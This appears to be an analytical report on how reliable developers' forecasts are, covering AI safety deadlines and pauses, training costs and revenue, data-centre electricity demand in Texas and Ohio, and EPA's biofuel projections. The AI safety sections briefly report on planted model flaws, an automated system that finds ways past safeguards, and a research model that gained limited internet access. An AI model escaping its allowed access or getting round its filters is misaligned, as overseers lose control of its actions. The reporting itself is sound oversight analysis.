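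Anthropic's interpretability researchers had found about 30 million features, roughly the concepts a model uses, in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case they had found at most about 3 percent of the medium-sized model's features. Another exercise was more encouraging. One team hid a flaw in a model and asked several others to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability.

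By October 2026 Anthropic had made interpretability a regular part of its testing. *Previous goals* (2026), the company's archive of its safety targets, records that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include evidence from interpretability. In July the company was still more confident in its other alignment tests and warned that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished by the model's release.

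Neither statement shows how close the company is to detecting "most" problems, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can plant flaws and count how many they find, but planted flaws may be easier to spot than those that arise on their own. The deadline is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end.

### The Seoul deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework would state which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came near them. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published policies, all from companies that had signed, so the realization rate is 60 percent (12 of 20).

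Some of the twelve had little left to do because they had published their policies before the pledge, Anthropic in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023. OpenAI's (2025) progress report, published three days before the Paris summit, cited that fourteen-month-old framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the deadline. xAI produced a draft and said it would update it within three months, but took about six, a delay ratio of 2. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu had published nothing.

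A company could meet the deadline with a weak document. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which compared AI developers' practice with aviation and nuclear power, urged developers to do risk management before the final training run. Seventeen months after the Paris summit, the independent reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) wrote that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. An official who counted only frameworks with those features would get a realization rate below 60 percent.

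Companies can also change a framework after the deadline, as OpenAI did two months after Paris. Fortune (2025) reported that the company stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions trained further for a particular use, and dropped persuasion from the risks its framework covered. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad that it had updated the document at all.

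### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's safety deadlines are easier to check than any other developer's. In February 2026 it began publishing a list of goals with target dates, and it keeps the old versions when it changes the list. The table covers every goal it had finished or withdrawn by October. The delay ratios are measured from the day Anthropic first set each target date.

| Goal | Set | Due | Result | Delay ratio |
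|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 19 February | 1 April | Done by 2 April | 1.0 |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 19 February | 1 April | Done 29 March | 0.9 |
| Publish proposals for regulating AI | 19 February | 1 July | Done by 8 July | 1.1 |
| Build an automated system that finds ways past its safeguards | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Done 6 October | 0.7 |
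| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | 2 April | 15 May | Mostly done 30 September | 4.2 |
| Prototype a way to prove which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | Done 30 September | 1.0 |
| Check systematically that Claude follows its published principles | 19 February | 1 October | Withdrawn 19 October | None |

The median ratio is about 1.0, even if the withdrawn goal counts as never finished. That is far better than the ratios of around 3 in the other industries. But several of these goals were to write a report or start a project, which a company can nearly always do on time if it decides to.

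The secure research environment was late because Anthropic moved staff to other security work it considered more urgent. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic changed the date to 30 September. Scoring the goal against the new date would give a ratio of 1.0 instead of 4.2, so an official needs the original date as well as the latest one.

The automated attack system is the best evidence that safety research can finish early. Anthropic called it a research problem and had only moderate confidence in the date. The company also set a clear test: the system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find weaknesses in its filters against biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations.

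The withdrawn goal had no such test. Anthropic did much of the work, but it tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than planned, and it stopped regularly checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing new. It said it wanted to think about which alignment goals work best. Anthropic (2026) still expects to carry out systematic alignment audits consistently by the time its AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

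### Anthropic's promise to pause

Conditional commitments do not require developers to project a date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public promise, first made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. METR lists a similar promise, to halt development if dangerous abilities arrive before protections are ready, as a feature that companies' policies share.

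Committing to safeguards in advance worked at least once, when Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had described its plans for the protections seven months earlier and had them ready for the launch. But eight days before the launch, it also narrowed its security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It made this change in version 2.2 of its safety policy and called it a minor revision. A company that sets its own safety requirements can change them shortly before they apply.

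On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The policy's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that it was high. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped. Some of the later protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

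*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the British research organisation GovAI, calls its initial reaction to the policy "rather negative", but notes that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic argued that if it stopped on its own, less careful competitors would get ahead. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there were now "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Every AI company already had that freedom, so regulators can't rely on it when planning.

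Anthropic's reasons are plausible, and a promise that a company knows it can't keep misleads officials more than no promise. But Anthropic withdrew the old promise at about the point when keeping it would have been most burdensome. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had decided that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out.

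### OpenAI's pauses

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI similarly promised that if a model reached a "Critical" level of danger, it would put safeguards in place during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. The rule first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI found that an unreleased model called Astra might be able to hack at the Critical level. OpenAI had just dealt with a cyberattack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

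On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. The largest planned run remained on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety, and its framework had committed it to doing so. OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. It had therefore acted before it was sure, as a good conditional commitment should lead a developer to do.

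It is harder to say how much of this the promise caused. OpenAI had stopped some work straight after the Hugging Face attack, before it reached any conclusion about Astra. It told Fortune that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but that the attack had made them more urgent. OpenAI had previously monitored only the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It extended the monitoring to all training and testing with tools for models above a certain level of ability, and now estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. This is different from the 20 percent it promised the Superalignment team, but it suggests that OpenAI can find large amounts of computing power for safety when a threat is immediate.

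In August OpenAI said it had added controls to keep risky work off the internet. Thirty-three days later it began a second pause, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. On 28 September, during that pause, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce a safety case before continuing such training, a standard it called an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a detailed, structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft already write them. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

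These are real changes, and OpenAI made them within weeks, but only after something had gone wrong. They therefore give no evidence about whether a safeguard promised in advance would arrive on time. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its own protections were good enough to make such a pause unnecessary. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary, reports that OpenAI now says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and wants all the leading companies to accept common checks. The proposal does not specify the threshold or how a company would pass, the parts Anthropic found hardest.

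### Why safety dates may slip more than capability dates

A company earns money when a new ability arrives and loses little if safety research is a year late. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on systems the company was not yet selling, lost the competition for chips. Unlike a drug company with a legal deadline for a safety study, OpenAI faced no penalty for closing the team. Anthropic built its biological weapons filters because its policy required them before it could launch a stronger model. Building them was similar engineering to building the product, and staff who wanted a launch had to finish them. Safety dates should therefore be more reliable when a product can't go on sale until the safeguard exists.

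Safety research also often lacks an agreed test. Developers stretch what counts as meeting a capability forecast too, as the argument over 90 percent of code showed, but an outsider can at least give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. OpenAI said it would have to convince the machine learning and safety community that it had solved superintelligence alignment. It named no test that would settle the matter, and researchers could disagree for years.

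Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of what its models could contribute to biological work and found that stronger models become available before such studies finish. If a company releases a better model every four months, a nine-month study will describe a model at least two generations old by the time it ends.

Growth in AI models can greatly delay a safety timeline. Suppose interpretability researchers can identify 3 percent of a model's concepts, and the number they can identify triples every year. (The growth rates here are invented.) If models stayed the same size, the researchers would reach 90 percent in about three years. If new models contained twice as many concepts each year, the share would grow only 1.5-fold a year, and reaching 90 percent would take more than eight years. The delay ratio would be 2.7, even though the researchers had worked exactly as fast as projected.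 If the number of concepts also tripled each year, the share would stay at 3 percent.

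## AI spending, prices and data-centre demand

Developers' projections of costs, revenue and electricity use should be easier to score than their projected dates for safety milestones, because dollars and megawatts can be counted and model safety has no agreed unit. The main risk is that a developer and an official can use the same word, such as "cost" or "revenue", for different quantities.

### Training costs

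In April 2024 Amodei told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that this would rise towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Developers rarely publish what a model cost, so outsiders usually calculate the cost from an estimate of the computing used in training.

Those estimates have usually been too high for Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations, such as one multiplication) to train. Kaplan added that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

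Suppose, as round illustrative figures, that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, which is 3 percent of Amodei's $5 billion. Amodei could still be right, because Kaplan's "most" allows for a few far more expensive models, and Amodei may have been counting the experiments and failed runs that come before the final one. But an official who assumed that an advanced model costs $5 billion would have expected very few companies to be able to build one.

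Kaplan also has a stake in the figure, because California's law on the most advanced models applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An official who relied on the public estimates could have wrongly placed a model above that threshold. An agency could check outside forecasts for solar power against published prices, but only the company has the records of how many operations it used to train a model.

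The same arithmetic can be used to check projections of electricity demand. Anthropic told the White House that by 2027 training a single leading model would need about five gigawatts. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, five gigawatts would run 3.6 million chips, which would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 hours. The projection, which has a year left to run, can therefore hold only if developers soon train vastly larger models, or if they use most of that power for research and for serving customers.

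### Prices and revenue

Sam Altman wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As evidence, he said the price per token (a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word) had dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

OpenAI's price list does not support Altman's example of a 150-fold price drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. GPT-4 first cost $30 for a million tokens of input and $60 for a million of output. GPT-4o launched at $5 and $15, a sixfold and a fourfold drop. A 150-fold drop does fit GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024 at 15 cents and 60 cents. Altman's rule that prices fall tenfold a year has better support. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had been falling between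 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, which puts Altman's figure near the cautious end.

People often overlook that falling AI prices are for "a given level of AI". If the price of a token falls tenfold but a new agent uses thirty times as many tokens on a job, the job costs three times as much and probably uses more electricity.

Revenue beat OpenAI's own forecast, and it beat outside forecasts by much more. In September 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI expected $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, and the company took in about $13 billion. In December 2024 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that a year later OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue of about $17 billion. The actual figure was about $30.5 billion.

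Part of that miss came from the starting figure. The survey Cotra answered gave a rate of $4.5 billion for the end of 2024, but a friend who looked into it thought $6.4 billion was closer. Cotra's forecast in effect multiplied the starting figure by 3.8. Multiplying $6.4 billion by the same amount gives $24 billion, which would have halved the error.

Cotra also noticed that the three companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to $17 billion. An annual rate is one month's revenue times twelve, so in a fast-growing business it is much higher than the revenue the company earned that year. An official who compared a projected rate with a year's actual revenue would have wrongly found a 44 percent shortfall. Cotra's middle forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of less than $60 billion and the same chance of more than $300 billion.

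Officials cannot tell from any of this whether a developer can pay its bills. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of planned computing is more than a hundred times its 2025 revenue.

### How Texas turned 100 megawatts into 27.6

Regulators already discount the electricity figures. The best-documented case is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state and plans its power lines.

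In 2025 the Texas utilities reported to ERCOT two kinds of request from large new customers. Some customers had signed an agreement and made a financial commitment. Others had signed nothing, and an officer of the utility had written to ERCOT to say that the request was viable. The data-centre company, which would have to build the project, did not sign that letter.

ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) adjusted these requests using three figures from recent projects. Projects due between 2022 and 2024 had started an average of 180 days late, so ERCOT moved every start date back by that much. Data centres due in those years, excluding cryptocurrency mines, had drawn an average of 49.8 percent of the power they requested, measured at their peak use. Finally, 55.4 percent of the projects due in 2024 that had only an officer's letter had been connected.

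The last two rates cover different failures, which is why ERCOT could multiply them. The Energy Systems Integration Group (2025), an association of grid specialists, calls one project realization, meaning whether anybody builds the thing, and the other load realization, meaning how much of its requested power it then uses. A 100-megawatt data centre with only a letter therefore became:

100 MW × 55.4% × 49.8% = 27.6 MW

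In June ERCOT changed its method for planning power lines (Haesler, 2025, *2025 RTP Load Update*). The table shows how each version of the method treated a request for 100 megawatts.

| Data centre asking for 100 MW | April 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With a signed contract | 49.8 MW | 100 MW |
| With only an officer's letter | 27.6 MW | 27.6 MW |
| Start date | 180 days later | As requested |

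In its June forecast, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, gave requested power backed by a signed contract 3.6 times the weight of power backed by a letter, up from 1.8 times before. This made the June figure a worse forecast, because ERCOT had no evidence that a contract makes a data centre use all the power it asked for. A grid operator may well still want lines that can carry everything a customer has contracted for.

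ERCOT also described the 55.4 percent in two ways. In April it was the share of projects that had connected, and in June it was the share of the projects' load that had connected. These shares can be very different. For example, if a group has five 50-megawatt projects and five 500-megawatt projects, and all the small ones but only one large one connect, then 60 percent of the projects have connected but only 27 percent of the load.

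The corrections cut the 2031 forecast by 31 percent, from 218 gigawatts to 150. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the new forecast for one year on 5 June 2025. At the meeting, commissioner Courtney Hjaltman said that applying ERCOT's percentages gave "different numbers" from ERCOT's own, and told ERCOT, "I want to see your work" (S&P Global, 2025). One likely reason for the mismatch is that the percentages applied only to some of the requests, and to none of the ordinary demand from homes and businesses, so multiplying the whole forecast by either percentage does not give 150 gigawatts.

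*Predicting the Unpredictable*, a later study by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, supports the 49.8 percent. They worked with ERCOT staff on meter records from 54 data centres and found that average maximum use rose for a year or two after opening, then levelled off at 40 to 50 percent of the approved connection capacity. But that curve comes from sites with at least four and a half years of records, which must have opened by early 2021, before the rush to build for AI. Only six of the 54 were large centres built for AI. If AI centres use more of their approved capacity than older ones, the correction will be too large for the projects that now dominate the queue.

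Rosenberg and colleagues were more worried that ERCOT's forecast was too high. ERCOT had applied rates from projects due in 2022 to 2024 to projects due as late as 2032, which have more time to fall through. Their own forecast matched ERCOT's until 2027 and then grew much more slowly.

### The 368-gigawatt forecast

In April 2026 ERCOT published a preliminary forecast that demand could peak at 367,790 megawatts in 2032. The record, set in August 2023, was 85,508 megawatts. Utility Dive reported that a 2025 state law had directed ERCOT to include the utilities' figures, and that ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, expected demand to grow less than the forecast showed. The forecast also put the 2026 peak at 112,000 megawatts, while ERCOT's short-term projection for that summer was 90,500 to 98,000.

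The queue explains much of this. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that companies could join it by filling in an information form, which attracted speculators. According to ERCOT (2026), requests had reached 445.8 gigawatts by April, of which 321 had no engineering study submitted and 5.9 had been connected.

Last year's percentages could not have turned ERCOT's queue into a usable forecast. Applying the 27.6 percent rate to the whole queue would still have left 123 gigawatts, well above the highest demand Texas had ever recorded. A rate based on past requests also depends on who was making them. If 55 of every 100 past requests were real and 300 speculative requests are then added to the next 100, the true rate drops to about 14 percent, and ERCOT would learn this only after the start dates had passed.

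Texas rules let ERCOT seek an adjustment to its load forecast if it has "actual historical realization rates or other objective, credible, independent information", as quoted by Texas Scorecard. In May, ERCOT proposed two methods to the commission in its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), one based on realization rates and one on other independent information.

The first updated the historical rate. ERCOT would take the computing projects that utilities reported in 2025 and that were due by 1 March 2026, use grid data and satellite images to see which had connected, and apply that success rate to the rest. The second replaced the utilities' numbers with the results of Batch Zero, a new one-time study of all requests of 75 megawatts or more. Batch Zero sorts projects into mature ones that count in full, ones that need study to see how much the grid can serve, and ones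 that must wait for a later batch. For a project that was not yet connected to count in full, its developer had to show, for example, financial security, binding contracts with builders and a confirmed customer.

ERCOT preferred Batch Zero because the state would build its power lines for the Batch Zero projects, so the forecast would match the construction plan (Woodfin, 2026, *System Operations Update*). But the numbers would not be ready until mid-August, which delayed the state's main reliability study. The commission chose Batch Zero on 18 June, and its members said this would ground planning in actual numbers (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT expected 100 gigawatts or more to pass into the first two groups.

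The August numbers did not arrive. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the process before any could go ahead. ERCOT (2026) told the commission that it had paused the study and stopped approving connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. That caught 17 projects, with 6.6 gigawatts of eventual demand, which had finished every other step. The analysts at BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion, as Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reported. (The match with the 49.8 percent is a coincidence.)

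The audit did address a weakness in Batch Zero, which had let developers meet several requirements by attestation, a legal declaration that they had, for example, ordered the equipment or signed the builder. ERCOT could now ask for the purchase orders and contracts, and inspect sites. It planned to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). In its earlier checks, only about 18 percent of the first 290 technical models that developers submitted were acceptable on first review.

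ERCOT issued provisional classifications on 3 September in its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), and set 10 December for its report on the audit. It recommended publishing no forecast until the classifications were final. Texas planners could have had a cruder figure based on the historical rate by June. In early December they were still waiting for a replacement, nearly eight months after ERCOT had rejected its own figure.

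### Contracts in Ohio

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had a similar problem and responded by charging customers for the power they requested. It stopped connecting new data centres in March 2023. Fifty customers eventually requested 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). AEP's Ohio customers had never used much more than 10 gigawatts in total.

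In May 2024 the utility AEP asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio for a special tariff (a set of prices and terms) for data centres. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a manufacturers' group backed a rival proposal. In July 2025 the commission adopted the version supported by AEP, the commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate, and told AEP to start connecting data centres again (PUCO 2025).

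Data centres above 25 megawatts must now sign 12-year contracts, with heavy exit fees, and pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less. A data centre that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses 50 pays for 85. Had it contracted for 58, it would have paid only for the 50 it used. A company can therefore still pad its request slightly at no extra charge, but doubling it is no longer free.

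AEP first asked the developers to pay for an engineering study, and those behind about 13 gigawatts of projects agreed. It then showed them the contract, and developers signed for 5.6 gigawatts. More than half of the remaining power dropped out at each step, leaving 19 percent of the original total. Developers had signed for another 12.2 gigawatts before the tariff existed, so AEP expects almost 18 gigawatts to come online by 2035.

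In The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, Ryan Augsburger, president of the manufacturers' association, disputes that anything has shrunk. He says the 30 gigawatts was a "speculative claim to the media" that AEP never used for planning, and that AEP has not changed what it tells the regional grid operator. If he is right, the tariff showed that the 30-gigawatt figure was unreliable but has not yet lowered the forecast that helps set customers' bills.

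Another objection is that the tariff drove away real projects. In *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge*, a March 2026 brief for the free-market Buckeye Institute, Prabhakar argues that data centres can move to another state or build their own gas turbines, leaving households to pay for a grid planned around customers who left. Prabhakar writes that a developer can install a turbine in 12 to 18 months but would wait four or five years to connect to the grid, though the source for the longer wait covers power plants joining the grid, not customers. Prabhakar also points to Indiana, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed up with a sister company of AEP Ohio.

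The Indiana example partly undercuts the argument, since the minimum charge there is 80 percent, and companies that accept 80 percent are unlikely to leave over 85 percent alone. Prabhakar gives no count of lost projects, and AEP's figures can't supply one because they don't distinguish speculators from serious companies that declined to sign and went elsewhere. Some serious companies may have left during the 28 months when AEP was connecting nobody. To count the lost projects, an investigator would have to trace those behind the missing 24 gigawatts by name and see how many were built elsewhere.

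### Correcting a number or charging for it

In 2025 Texas let developers request as much power as they liked and corrected the total afterwards. This method is quick and drives no developers away, but counting each 100-megawatt request as 27.6 megawatts can give a sensible total for a hundred projects and still be wrong about every one. That makes it hard for engineers to decide where to run power lines. The method also gives developers no reason to request less next time.

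Ohio's tariff made it expensive for data-centre developers to request more power than they need, a remedy that economists have studied in many other settings. AEP now knows which developers intend to build, and where. The process involved a regulatory case that took nearly 14 months and a freeze on new connections, and it may have driven away some investment.

The two corrections can't simply be combined. Applying the Texas figure of 49.8 percent to Ohio's 5.6 gigawatts would give 2.8 gigawatts, which is probably too low. The Texas data centres paid little for requesting twice what they needed, whereas Ohio's would pay for any excess for 12 years, so they have probably requested closer to what they will use. The more the tariff deters excess requests, the more the Texas discount would understate Ohio's demand.

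Texas moved much closer to Ohio's approach when it chose Batch Zero, because a developer now needs money and contracts behind a request for power before it counts in full. The results will be easier to compare in a few years, when meters in both states have recorded how much power the accepted projects draw.

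## How government agencies calculate a correction

The Texas grid operator calculated its 49.8 percent figure from data centres that had already opened. Other agencies also use past projects to correct developers' figures, and some have done so for more than twenty years. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) corrects forecasts of fuel production, and the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, corrects cost estimates for untried types of power plant. Britain's Treasury and its Department for Transport correct cost estimates for public projects.

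### Projecting a fuel that nobody made

In 2007 Congress ordered American refiners to buy growing amounts of cellulosic biofuel, a fuel made from switchgrass, farm waste and other fibrous plant material. Nobody was making it on a commercial scale yet, but the law required 100 million gallons in 2010, 250 million in 2011 and 500 million in 2012. Congress told EPA to project each year's output in advance, based on an EIA estimate, and to cut the requirement to that amount if it was lower. If the projection was too high, refiners would have to buy more fuel than existed or pay a penalty.

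Both agencies relied heavily on what the owners of the planned plants told them. For 2012, EIA assumed that a commercial plant would operate at 25 percent of capacity in its first year. EPA used the owners' expected start-up dates.

| Million gallons | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA's projection | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA's projection | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Actual output | 0 | 0 | Not known when the court ruled |

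EIA's projection for 2011 was more cautious than EPA's but still far too high. A 25 percent factor corrects for plants that start slowly, but these plants produced nothing. ERCOT avoided this mistake by using separate rates for whether a data centre connects and how much power it draws once connected.

The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued EPA over the 2012 figure and won on the main point before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). EPA had written that it meant to balance the uncertainty in its projection against the aim of "promoting growth" in the industry. The judges held that Congress had asked for a prediction of what would actually happen, and that EPA's method did not take "neutral aim at accuracy".

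A footnote defines a method as tilted if its possible overestimates, weighted by likelihood, add up to more than its possible underestimates, weighted the same way. This is bias in the sense of average error. A neutral method can therefore overestimate most of the time, as long as its rarer underestimates are large enough to balance the overestimates.

The oil companies also argued that EPA should not have relied on plant owners who had predicted significant production for 2011 and made none. The court disagreed. It called producers "an almost inevitable source of information" and noted that EIA depended on them too, so EPA could use their figures with "suitable caution". But the court also held that a forecasting method can become less reasonable the longer an agency keeps it, because the agency has to take its past errors into account. When EPA set the figure for 2012, it knew that its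 2011 projection had been 6.6 million gallons too high.

EPA could point to earlier cases in which the court had allowed technology forcing, which means setting standards that no company could yet meet. In one case, about diesel engines, EPA had only to identify the main steps still needed and give plausible reasons to think the industry would manage them in time. That standard put pressure on the industry with the expertise to solve the problem. With cellulosic fuel, EPA put the pressure on refiners instead, and the court summed up EPA's message to the fuel's producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The producers owned the plants, understood the process and stood to profit.

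An agency that wants to force firms to develop a technology can openly set an ambitious target, but it can't get the same effect by raising its forecast. The law must allow such a target, and the firms must be able to affect whether it is met.

### EPA's percentile method

EPA changed its method several times after the ruling. In *Renewable Fuel Standard Program* (2018), which set the requirement for 2019, EPA calculated a range of possible output for a group of plants, then used the group's past results to choose a projection within that range. It no longer tried to judge how likely each plant was to succeed.

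The low end of EPA's range is what the plants made in the latest twelve months, which is zero for a plant that has never sold any fuel. For the high end, EPA takes the expected start-up date and assumes that output climbs in a straight line to full capacity over six months. A plant with a capacity of 12 million gallons a year that is due to open on 1 April would make 3 million gallons by the end of September and another 3 million from October to December, so the high end is 6 million. If the producer expects less, EPA uses the producer's figure.

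After each year ends, EPA works out where actual output fell in the range:

percentile = (actual − low) ÷ (high − low)

EPA's "percentile" is a position within a range, not a share of outcomes. The agency keeps separate records for new producers and for those that have already made fuel consistently at commercial scale.

| Group and year | Low end | High end | Actual output | EPA's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
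| New, 2016 | 0 | 76 | 1.06 | 1st |
| New, 2017 | 0 | 33 | 8.79 | 27th |
| New, 2018 | 0 | 47 | 4.16 | 9th |
| Proven, 2016 | 2 | 5 | 3.28 | 43rd |
| Proven, 2017 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.02 | −14th |
| Proven, 2018 | 7 | 24 | 9.86 | 17th |

(Volumes are in millions of gallons.) The negative figure for 2017 means that the proven plants made less than the bottom of their range. The three-year averages are the 12th percentile for new producers and the 15th for proven ones. For 2019 the ranges were 0 to 10 million gallons and 14 to 44 million, so:

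New producers: 0 + 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 million gallons

Proven producers: 14 + 0.15 × 30 = 18.5 million gallons

EPA rounded these to 1 million and 19 million gallons, a total of 20 million. In its rule for 2020, EPA reported that new producers had made nothing in 2019 and proven producers had made about 15.5 million gallons, with the last three months estimated. The projection was therefore about 29 percent too high.

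That was much more accurate than EPA's earlier percentiles would have been. In its rules for 2016 and 2017, EPA used the 25th percentile for new producers and the 50th for proven ones. Those percentiles would have given 31.5 million gallons for 2019, twice the actual output, and the high ends of the ranges added up to 54 million. But assuming that every plant would repeat its last twelve months of production would have given 14 million, which was closer to the actual output than EPA's projection.

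EPA projected 14 million gallons for 2018, about a third more than the final output of 10.6 million. In December 2018 the agency had defended the method by saying that output matched the projection, but its output figure included an estimate for the last three months of the year. After correcting the 2018 results and adding those for 2019, EPA lowered its percentiles to the 9th for new producers and the 10th for proven ones.

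Three years of results is also a very small sample. Without 2017, the average for new producers would have been the 5th percentile instead of the 12th. The standard error of the average, which measures how far chance might have moved it, is about 8 points. An error of that size either way hardly matters for a range of 0 to 10 million gallons, but for the 2016 range of 0 to 76 million, it would put the projection anywhere from about 3 to 15 million.

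EPA considered dropping 2016 from the 2019 calculation. It kept the year because more data would reduce the effect of flukes, even though older results might describe an industry that had since changed. The industry had changed a good deal. Neither of the two plants in the new group for 2019 had been in that group in 2016 or 2017, so two of the three results that set their discount came entirely from other producers.

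Fuel producers complained that the method was backward-looking. Some wanted EPA not to discount their figures at all, and others wanted a separate percentile for each plant. EPA answered that it did not have the data or expertise to weigh everything that might affect each plant, and that it had tried to do so from 2010 to 2013 with "very poor results". EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025) recounts that the D.C. Circuit upheld the agency's use of producers' start-up dates, ranges and percentiles in 2017.

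Producers gain from a high projection because refiners then have to buy more fuel. EPA limits how far producers can raise it by calculating the high end from a plant's capacity and ignoring any higher forecast from the producer. A producer can still raise the projection by giving an early start-up date. If the plant then opens late, the group's percentile drops, and the following year EPA applies a larger discount to every company in the group, even those that reported honestly.

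### Why projections ran high again in 2024

Refiners met more than 95 percent of the cellulosic requirement with gas rather than liquid fuel. The gas was purified from landfills and other waste, and some trucks and buses burn it. EPA had also projected gas volumes plant by plant, and for 2017 it expected 298 million gallons (measured by energy content) when the actual volume was about 240 million. From 2018 it treated the gas as a mature industry and applied the latest yearly growth rate to the total. For 2019 it increased the 2017 volume of 239.5 million gallons by 29 percent a year for two years, which gave 399 million. Its later estimate of the actual volume was 418 million.

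In July 2023 EPA used past growth again to set requirements for three years at once. It projected 1.09 billion credits for 2024, where one credit stands for the energy in a gallon of ethanol. Producers generated 1.01 billion, about 7 percent less, and in July 2025 EPA cut the requirement to match. It had lowered Congress's targets every year from 2010 to 2022, but had never before lowered a volume it had set itself. The error for 2025 was larger, and EPA cut that year's requirement by 12 percent, from 1.38 billion credits to 1.21 billion, according to J. J. Keller's trade summary *EPA delivers 2026–2027 renewable fuel volumes*.

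EPA estimated that the cut for 2024 saved $187 million. It multiplied the 80 million missing credits by $2.34, the difference in price between a cellulosic credit and the cheaper kind that would replace it. The result is a rough estimate of the cost of an original figure that was 7 percent too high.

EPA used the percentile method only for liquid fuel, so that method was not the cause. EPA's *Set 2 Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the 2025 cut to a shortfall in production. The agency's reply to public comments, EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), more usefully attributes it to a shortage of vehicles that could burn the gas. Refiners can use a credit only after someone has documented that the gas went into a vehicle. The growth rate had predicted gas production reasonably well, but EPA had assumed that production would set the limit, as it always had.

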